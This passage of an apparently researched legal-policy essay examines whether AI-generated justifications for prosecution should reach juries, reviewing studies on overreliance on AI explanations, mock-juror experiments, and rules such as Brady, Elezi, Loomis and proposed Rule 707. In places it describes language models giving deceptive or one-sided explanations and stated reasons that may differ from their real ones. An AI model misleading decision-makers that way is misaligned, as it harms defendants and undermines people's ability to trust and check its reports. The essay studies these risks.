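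In one of the best-known studies, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify product reviews and answer questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence in it.

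Later work has found that explanations do help in some conditions, such as when they make the AI's advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies with 731 participants. People tried to find the way out of a maze while a simulated AI system suggested an exit. In hard mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, an explanation that was easy to check made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. In easy mazes, it made little difference. People also relied less on bad advice when they stood to earn more money for a correct answer.

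A justification for prosecution can contain both kinds of claim. A juror who has watched the footage can quickly check the pharmacy memo's claim about the tills. To test the memo's rejection of the woman's explanation, the juror has to think through the whole case, which the memo seems to make unnecessary. An omission is even harder to catch, because nothing in the memo would prompt the juror to notice that it leaves out her receipt.

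The particular reader must also be able to see the errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut this by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers then added images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, some of which had nothing to do with the illness. Accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Despite their training, most of the clinicians apparently missed the evidence in the images that the model was wrong.

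That result gives us less reason to expect that a professional judge would not be misled by a justification that might mislead a jury. A judge might spot a memo's legal mistakes at once, but has no special training in noticing when a score depends on an irrelevant feature of the police report.

Explanations from language models worsen the problem because they read like a knowledgeable person's reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A memo would thus be safer if it linked every statement to a page of the file or a minute of the footage, and an inconsistent memo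 would be safer than a consistent one.

Wrong explanations can be more persuasive than right ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 589 people to rate whether news headlines were true. Some participants saw only a model's false verdict on a headline, while others also saw a deceptive explanation for it. Adding the explanation increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones, and deceptive explanations changed more minds than honest ones. The content of an explanation mattered to participants, who found it less credible when its logic was invalid.

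The researchers had instructed the model to deceive, which a prosecutor's office presumably would not do. But the English officer who asked Copilot for a statement that would make a judge weep came close to doing so, and a model that leans towards prosecution can produce a one-sided argument without being asked. Participants also had little reason to investigate a headline, and no one argued the other side. In court, the defence would answer the memo, which should help if the lawyer has found the error. The defence's reply is the strongest reason to doubt that effects from online experiments would be as large in a contested trial.

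### Mock jurors and evidence from algorithms

Few experiments have shown AI evidence to people acting as jurors. In the most detailed, *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) analysed the answers of 569 American adults who read testimony about an attempted robbery of a convenience store. The only evidence against the accused was a comparison between a bullet from the shop and a gun found in his car. Depending on the version, a firearms examiner testified that the bullet matched the gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

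Half of the versions added an algorithm that scored the similarity of two bullets from 0 to 1. Its score was 0.989 for a match, 0.34 for an inconclusive result and 0.034 for bullets that did not match. The examiner explained what the score meant, and someone who had helped develop the algorithm described how it worked and its limits. Some versions also included pictures. Participants then rated the evidence, estimated the probability that Cole was guilty and gave a verdict.

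| Examiner's conclusion | Share who convicted Cole |
|---|---|
| Bullets did not match | 5 percent (10 of 196) |
| Inconclusive | 7 percent (13 of 191) |
| Bullets matched | 62 percent (112 of 182) |

The examiner's conclusion made a very large difference, but the researchers could detect no effect from the algorithm. The estimates showed no sign that participants mistook the similarity score for the probability of guilt, as the researchers had worried they would. That mistake would have produced estimates near 34 percent for a score of 0.34. Many participants who accepted the match to the gun still acquitted Cole, because it did not prove that he had fired the shot.

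This is encouraging, but the experiment was a weak test of deference. The algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment tested only whether a second source of agreement added anything, not what jurors do when a machine is wrong or contradicts a human witness. About 89 percent of participants also put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, which left little room for an algorithm to raise their ratings. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression and recommend tougher cross-examination in future versions of the experiment. Participants felt they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's comparison, even after an expert had explained it.

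Ten people convicted Cole even though the only evidence in the case pointed away from him. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that they reasoned badly or believed that people whose cases reach trial are generally unlikely to be innocent. A justification for prosecution would give people who hold that belief specific reasons to support it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports the two experiments closest to a recommendation about guilt. Participants read testimony and judged a case, seeing an AI system's assessment either before or after giving their own view. In both experiments, when the assessment was wrong, participants who had seen it first judged less accurately than those who had judged first. Accuracy here means agreement with what the testimony indicated.

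Correct advice did not help as much as wrong advice hurt. Seeing correct advice first appeared to improve judgments in the first experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample and a finer scale. If that holds generally, a system that gives early advice would have to be right much more often than wrong just to avoid making judgments worse overall. Jurors who read a charging memo before the first witness would be seeing the advice first, which was the order that did worse.

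*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert human. The study took place in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help to choose the sentence as well as the verdict. In two online experiments, each with more than 1,700 people, participants read murder cases with and without mitigating circumstances and saw a judgment about the sentence, not about guilt, from a human judge or an AI system. They showed no preference for one over the other. This could mean that they followed both or neither, but it does not support the idea that a machine's opinion carries special authority with lay people.

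AI advice can also reduce a bias. People tend to doubt a confident eyewitness who cites a feature, such as the suspect's eyes, more than one who simply says they recognise the suspect. In *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues tested AI assistance with 1,010 people and found that it could reduce this bias in some circumstances but not others. This kind of help concerns one piece of evidence, and an expert could give it from the witness stand.

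### From bail to verdicts

Apparently no published experiment has tested how mock jurors respond to an AI system's recommendation to prosecute, with or without reasons. A good experiment would give all participants the same trial. One group would see no recommendation, and the others would see a recommendation alone, one with a memo giving sound reasons, or one with a memo containing a planted error. The researchers would tell some memo readers that a prosecutor wrote it and others that software did. Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from studies of similar decisions, which differ from a verdict in ways that could make AI advice either more or less influential.

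Some differences suggest that jurors would rely on a machine less than bail judges do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, hearings generally lasted under five minutes, and the judges usually decided beforehand from the same report that contained the recommendation. Jurors may hear days of testimony and argument, so they have much more to weigh against a memo. Bail decisions also rely on forecasts, which the tools are designed to make. A juror might reasonably think that a computer is good at forecasting but poor at telling whether a woman forgot to pay.

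Other differences suggest that jurors would rely on the AI more than bail judges do. Bail judges see the same tool week after week and learn where it goes wrong. One told Yacoby and colleagues that it was useless for domestic violence cases. Bail judges also regard the decision as theirs to make as professionals. Jurors lack that experience and have no professional stake in the decision, and they would probably assume that prosecutors chose the system because it works.

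In Wisconsin, advice to impose cash bail raised its use from 43 to 52 percent. If advice to prosecute moved juries as much, they would convict about eight more of every hundred defendants in cases where they saw it. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure, but a "modest" effect of that size would be tolerable in bail, where the law invites judges to consider risk, and intolerable in a verdict.

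How well the field studies apply to a trial depends on who is deciding. They are fairly good evidence about a professional judge who sits alone, sees many AI justifications and learns how the system tends to behave, though less good if that judge faces re-election. The experiments that gave lay people written explanations are a closer match for a jury reading one fluent memo for the first time. In those experiments, people accepted bad advice more often when it came with reasons, unless the reasons made the mistake easy to see.

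## Rules between showing everything and showing nothing

A court can control who sees a justification, when they see it and what they learn alongside it. At least seven such rules are possible. Most are adapted from law or practice developed for other purposes, so there is some record of how those work.

### The defence sees it and decides

Under this rule, the prosecutor would give the accused's lawyer the justification before trial, along with the prompt, the documents the system read and the software version. Jurors would learn about the justification only if the lawyer chose to use it. In the pharmacy case, the lawyer could point out the false claim about the tills, ask the office to reconsider the charge, and never mention the system in court.

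The nearest American model is the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in a killing, but said his companion was the killer. The prosecution had shown his lawyer several of the companion's statements but withheld the one admitting the killing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. It upheld an order for a new hearing on Brady's sentence. The Court later defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome.

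Most AI justifications would fall outside this duty. A memo recommending prosecution does not, on its face, help the accused. If it mentions a material weakness in the case, such as an untested substance, the prosecutor must disclose that weakness but need not hand over the memo. Even advice against the charge might not qualify. In *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), prosecutors had not disclosed a polygraph result suggesting that one of their witnesses had lied. The Supreme Court held that the result was not evidence for the purpose of this duty, because state law barred the defence from using it even to challenge the witness. A prosecutor could make the same argument about an AI system's score that no court would admit.

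American law also protects a lawyer's work product, meaning the notes, drafts and analyses prepared for a case. The Supreme Court recognised this protection in a civil case in 1947 because lawyers need some privacy to think, and later extended it to criminal cases. The federal rules of criminal procedure exempt from disclosure most internal documents that a government lawyer or agent makes while investigating or prosecuting a case. A junior prosecutor's charging memo clearly qualifies. A language model's memo probably does too if a prosecutor wrote the prompt, since the prompt and the reply would show what the prosecutor thought important. The argument is weaker for software that automatically scores every file the police upload, because the score does not reveal any lawyer's thinking.

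The duty under *Brady* overrides work-product protection, but courts have mostly applied it to the facts in internal documents, not the opinions. The Ninth Circuit took this view of prosecutors' opinions in 2006. Lawmakers would therefore have to create a new right for the defence to see the whole justification.

Many defence lawyers would then struggle to use it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in American public defence, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked about software that produces leads or evidence, such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Interviewees found it hard to learn how companies had built and tested the software and how police had used it. They said judges and jurors tended to accept its output uncritically. The interviewees relied on experts to tell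 them what to request and to explain flaws in court. But they had trouble finding experts who were available and willing, and their offices lacked the money to hire their own.

Several interviewees were frustrated that when a judge let them examine a tool rigorously, prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence. Doing so would not end a dispute about a charging memo, because a prosecutor cannot withdraw advice that has already led to the charge. To enforce access, a judge would need another penalty for refusing it, such as dismissing the case.

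Lack of time is the other obstacle. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. Some defenders in New Orleans once had more than 19,000 misdemeanours a year, which left seven minutes for each client. Seven minutes might be enough to notice that the pharmacy memo is wrong about the tills, but not to rerun the system without the earlier arrest and compare the scores. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each difficulty is, but the caseload figures suggest that lack of time is widespread.

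A lawyer who shows jurors the false sentence about the tills also risks having them see the rest of the memo, including the score. When one side introduces part of a document, the federal rules of evidence let the other side introduce any other part that jurors should in fairness consider with it.

### A judge sees it on a challenge to the prosecution

A judge, not the jury, decides whether a prosecution is improper, so a court could show the justification to that judge and never to the jurors.

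Such a hearing might work like the one in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which concerns police who obtain a search warrant with a false statement. If the accused makes a substantial preliminary showing that an officer lied or was reckless, and that the warrant depended on the false statement, the judge holds a hearing. If the accused then proves the claim, the judge strikes out the statement. If what remains does not establish probable cause, the prosecution cannot use what the search found.

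A judge could test an AI justification in the same way, by crossing out the woman's earlier arrest on the readable model's printout or by ordering the office to rerun a language model without the arrest. A judge has weeks to do this and can appoint an expert.

The law requires probable cause for a charge, and the woman left the shop with unpaid goods in her coat. The system's threshold for recommending prosecution is only the office's policy, so the judge could prove that the old arrest tipped the recommendation and still have no ground to dismiss the case. Similarly, in the English boy's case, the High Court found that the nonexistent authority made no difference.

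Claims of discrimination give a judge more power, but few defendants get past the early stages. Under *United States v. Armstrong*, a defendant who wants the prosecution's records must first produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not. The defendants in that case listed 24 crack cocaine cases in which every defendant was Black. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because the list did not identify any such people.

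An office that logged its system's advice would hold far better evidence. It could search the logs for similar cases, or rerun the file with the suspect's race changed. But the accused would need some of this evidence to get the rest. This rule would uncover much more if the defence automatically received the logs, or if a judge could order a test without the preliminary showing.

It would still not help the many defendants who plead guilty before anyone challenges the charge. In a trial without a jury, another judge would have to hear the challenge, which could be hard to arrange in a small court.

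### Professional judges see it and lay judges do not

German courts already divide information in this way, as the European Court of Human Rights explains in *Elezi v. Germany* (2008). A German indictment states the charges and gives the "essential results of the investigations", a summary of the evidence and of the prosecutor's view of it. Professional judges read the whole document, but the prosecutor reads only the charges aloud at trial. National guidelines say that lay judges should not receive the indictment, although in complicated cases they may receive a copy of the charges after they are read out.

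The guidelines are not a statute, and German judges have disagreed about whether the practice makes sense. The Supreme Court of the German Reich reasoned that lay judges might confuse the summary with what they heard at trial, while professional judges were trained to keep the two apart. In 1960, a panel of the Federal Court of Justice doubted this, because lay judges have the same vote as professionals and the law does not provide for treating them differently. In 1997, another panel tended to share those doubts but did not have to decide. It allowed lay judges to read transcripts of intercepted calls to help them follow the evidence, but distinguished the transcripts from the summary, which contains the prosecutor's assessment of the suspicion. An AI system's justification for prosecution contains the same kind of assessment.

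*Elezi* arose because a court departed from the practice. Berlin prosecutors charged a man, his sister and four others with smuggling people into Germany. The summary took up more than half of the 641-page indictment. When the sister confessed, the court separated her case from her brother's, but the same three professional and two lay judges still heard both. She would say only that she admitted what the summary described, so the professional judges gave the lay judges a copy of it. The summary also covered the evidence against her brother, whose trial was still going on.

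The brother argued that the lay judges could no longer be impartial. They replied in identical written statements that they could keep the two cases separate, and that the presiding judge had explained that the summary was the prosecution's view. The court rejected his complaint and, after 42 hearings, convicted him of trafficking and acquitted him of planning a robbery.

The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a fair trial. It considers whether a judge was personally biased and whether there were enough safeguards to exclude reasonable doubt about the judge's impartiality. The accused's fear of bias matters, but it needs an objective basis. An unlawful step or a fundamental departure from normal practice that harmed the accused would provide one. Breaching the guidelines was not enough here, because the lay judges had received the summary in someone else's case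 to explain a confession. The presiding judge's explanation also helped persuade the Court that the verdict was based on the trial. The Court added that knowing the whole indictment does not make a professional judge partial, but it left open whether lay judges should have equal access.

The judgment sets a minimum standard of fairness. It does not establish that the summary had no influence on the lay judges, and the dice experiment suggests that their own assurances are weak evidence. The special circumstances that *Elezi* relied on would also be absent if a court routinely gave lay judges an AI memo about the accused.

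Keeping the memo from lay judges can protect the accused because German law requires a two-thirds majority for a conviction. On a panel of five, two lay judges who have not read the memo can block a conviction by voting together. But the experiments on anchoring give little reason to think that training protects professional judges from the memo's influence. The professional judges also deliberate with the lay judges, and may repeat an argument from the memo without saying, or even remembering, where it came from.

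### Jurors learn only of advice against prosecution

Under a narrower rule, related to Henderson's question about prosecutors who override a machine, jurors would learn of the system's advice only if it had opposed the charge. Some American evidence rules already favour the accused in this way. The accused may offer evidence of their own good character, but the prosecution may generally offer character evidence only in response. The federal hearsay rules also let a party in a criminal trial use the findings of an official investigation against the government, but not against the accused.

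A good reason for the asymmetry is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If jurors will give a machine's advice too much weight, the mistake should favour the accused. The burden of proof is a weaker reason, because it only determines who loses if the evidence falls short. It doesn't make evidence for the defence more reliable, and jurors already apply it when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

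Probability also gives the asymmetry some support, because if a system nearly always recommends prosecution, its advice against prosecuting is more informative than its advice in favour. This holds only if the advice reflects something jurors would not already learn from the trial evidence. Otherwise, jurors who treated the advice as new evidence would be counting the same evidence twice in the accused's favour.

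A system might advise against prosecuting the woman at the pharmacy because $46 of cosmetics is not worth a trial. A juror told only that "the system advised against prosecution" could easily take this as doubt about her guilt. To prevent this, the court would have to disclose only advice given because the evidence was weak, but a language model's stated reason may not be its real one.

Jurors may also draw conclusions from silence. If they know that the office consults the system in every case and that courts disclose only negative advice, they can infer from hearing nothing that the system favoured prosecution. With the rates in the earlier example, that inference should raise a sensible juror's estimate of the chance of guilt by only about one percentage point, or about half a point if the office consults the system in half its cases and chooses them without regard to guilt. But a juror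 who mistakes the hidden recommendation for strong independent evidence could be misled as badly as if the court had disclosed it.

A judge could tell jurors to draw no conclusion from silence about the AI, as American judges do on request when an accused person does not testify. But jurors can already see that the accused has not testified, whereas many would not think about AI until the judge mentioned it. The problem would therefore grow as the rule became better known.

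Prosecutors could also avoid creating negative advice. They might stop consulting the system on doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful, or rerun it until it recommended prosecution. If a language model has a 30 percent chance of recommending prosecution on each run, and the runs are independent, five runs give an 83 percent chance of at least one favourable memo. The rule would work only if the system automatically recorded every run and the court counted them all.

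### A provisional view first

A court could ask each juror to write down a provisional view after the last witness, then show them the AI system's reasons and let them reconsider. Jurors would then form their first view before seeing the AI's assessment, so they could not use it as a starting point.

California uses a similar sequence to reduce racial bias in charging. A prosecutor first reads a version of the case without details that suggest the suspect's race and decides whether it merits a charge. The prosecutor then reads the full file and makes the final decision. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why. People can request that record only after sentencing or dismissal, so the trial jury never sees it.

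The Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes software for the first stage. The lab tested the software on thousands of cases in San Francisco and Yolo County. It reports that the software hides race-related information almost as well as is theoretically possible, but this does not establish that the two-stage review makes charging decisions fairer. In 2022, California lawmakers passed AB-2778, which required race-blind charging across the state by 2025.

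The evidence on having jurors judge first and see the AI system's reasons afterward is mixed. Judging first helped people when an AI system's advice was wrong, but the eight bail judges ignored explanations they received after announcing a decision. Committing to a view first protects jurors from a bad memo, but it may also stop them from learning from a good one.

The comparison with California also fails at the second stage. A prosecutor needs the full file because it contains evidence. Jurors have heard the evidence by then, so the memo can usefully add only an inference that both lawyers missed, such as one drawn from the nine minutes between the end of the woman's call and her receipt. Jurors would have to read the memo before the closing speeches so that her lawyer could answer it.

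Delaying the memo does not prevent double counting. A juror who has already written down 75 percent may be even more likely to treat the memo as new evidence, because it arrives separately.

The written views would help show whether the memo had changed any votes. If seven jurors wrote "guilty" before reading it and all twelve later voted to convict, an appeal court would have reason to look closely at the memo, although deliberation or the closing speeches might also explain the change. In the United States, lawyers using the written views to challenge a verdict would probably have to overcome a federal rule that generally bars evidence from jurors about their deliberations in such challenges.

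### Written warnings

A court could instead show jurors the justification with a statement of its limits. This would follow *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores at sentencing if they observed certain limits and cautions. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the program that produced the scores.

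Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. According to the court's opinion (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, FindLaw), the sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. An expert later testified that judges did not know how COMPAS compared one person with others, or even whether those others came from Wisconsin.

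The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn that:

- the company keeps secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
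- the scores compare the person with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study validating them for Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- users must keep monitoring such tools and updating them as populations change
- the corrections department developed its use of the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

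Loomis's own case gives reason to doubt that warnings work. His presentence report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them in ruling out probation. The judge later said that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. But COMPAS scores are based partly on the defendant's criminal file, so a judge who cites both a person's history and the score risks counting that history twice.

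A warning for jurors could be more specific than the Wisconsin list. In the pharmacy case, it might say that the score is not a probability of guilt, and that the system read nothing beyond the evidence in court, so its agreement with the prosecutor is not additional proof. That would at least address double counting. Other useful warnings would be harmful. For instance, the judge could not tell jurors that the score partly reflects an old arrest without telling them about the arrest.

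Research on instructions to disregard evidence suggests that even a well-explained warning would only partly work. Juries also lack the safeguard that the court in *Loomis* relied on most. A Wisconsin judge must state reasons that would support the sentence without the score, and a higher court can check them, but American juries give no reasons.

### A reliability test

The last approach is to admit a justification only if the system that produced it has proved reliable. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is based on this idea. An early version, quoted in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Many commentators thought this was too broad.

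Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a narrower draft from May. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", words that would cover a charging system. Whoever offered its output would have to notify the other side and prove that the output:

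- will help the fact-finder
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of the last three points, such as validation tests. The accompanying note tells judges to consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it, and whether its output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find it unreliable, unless studies show a low error rate. The note also recommends telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

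These requirements would catch some hidden errors. For example, a system that scored the same police report differently depending on whether a prosecutor or a defence lawyer asked would probably fail them. But a generally reliable system can still produce a wrong memo, so the judge would also have to examine how the system handled the case in question.

For a charging memo, the requirement to help the fact-finder might matter more than accuracy. A recommendation based entirely on the trial evidence adds nothing to that evidence, so a judge who took this requirement seriously could exclude the memo without deciding whether the system was reliable. This is not explicit in the draft, and another judge might think that a clear summary of the evidence was helpful in itself.

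The draft also applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A prosecutor's view that a case deserves a charge is not normally expert testimony. Even a qualified expert may not tell a federal jury whether the accused had the mental state that the offence requires. That would rule out the pharmacy memo's claim of deliberate concealment, the only part of the memo that addresses the real dispute.

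Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes another solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Bellin points out that no American evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the accused as the culprit. He would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which ones jurors may hear. The exception for official investigations might then let the accused use a memo against the government, but not let the government use one against the accused. That would come close to disclosing only advice against prosecution.

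Neither solution is about to become law. Law360 reported that officials are close to shelving Rule 707. Public comment ended in February 2026, and the committee decided in May not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed.

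### How the rules compare

Some of these rules depend on others. The defence can hardly challenge a prosecution before a judge or contest a system's reliability without access to the justification. Warnings and provisional views matter only once a court decides to show jurors the justification.

The rules also differ in what they protect against. Some limit anchoring or double counting, while others help uncover errors that a reader could not detect from the justification alone.

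| Rule | Anchoring | Double counting | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence sees it and decides | Avoided unless the defence uses it | Avoided unless the defence uses it | The defence can find it, given time, expert help and access to the system |
| A judge sees it on a challenge | Avoided for jurors | Avoided for jurors | The judge can order tests, but few challenges get that far |
| Professional judges see it and lay judges do not | Remains for professionals, who may pass it on | Remains for professionals, who may pass it on | Professionals may catch legal mistakes but miss improper influences on the score |
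| Jurors learn only of advice against prosecution | Favours the accused when disclosed, but silence may suggest a recommendation | Possible in either direction | Remains, and nobody checks the advice that favoured prosecution |
| Jurors record a provisional view first | Probably reduced | Remains | Remains |
| Jurors see it with written warnings | Largely remains | Reduced if the warning explains the problem and jurors follow it | Jurors learn that errors are possible but not where they are |
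| It must pass a reliability test | Remains if the judge admits it | Avoided only if the judge excludes output that adds nothing | Tests can reveal faults in the system, but may miss a fault in one memo |
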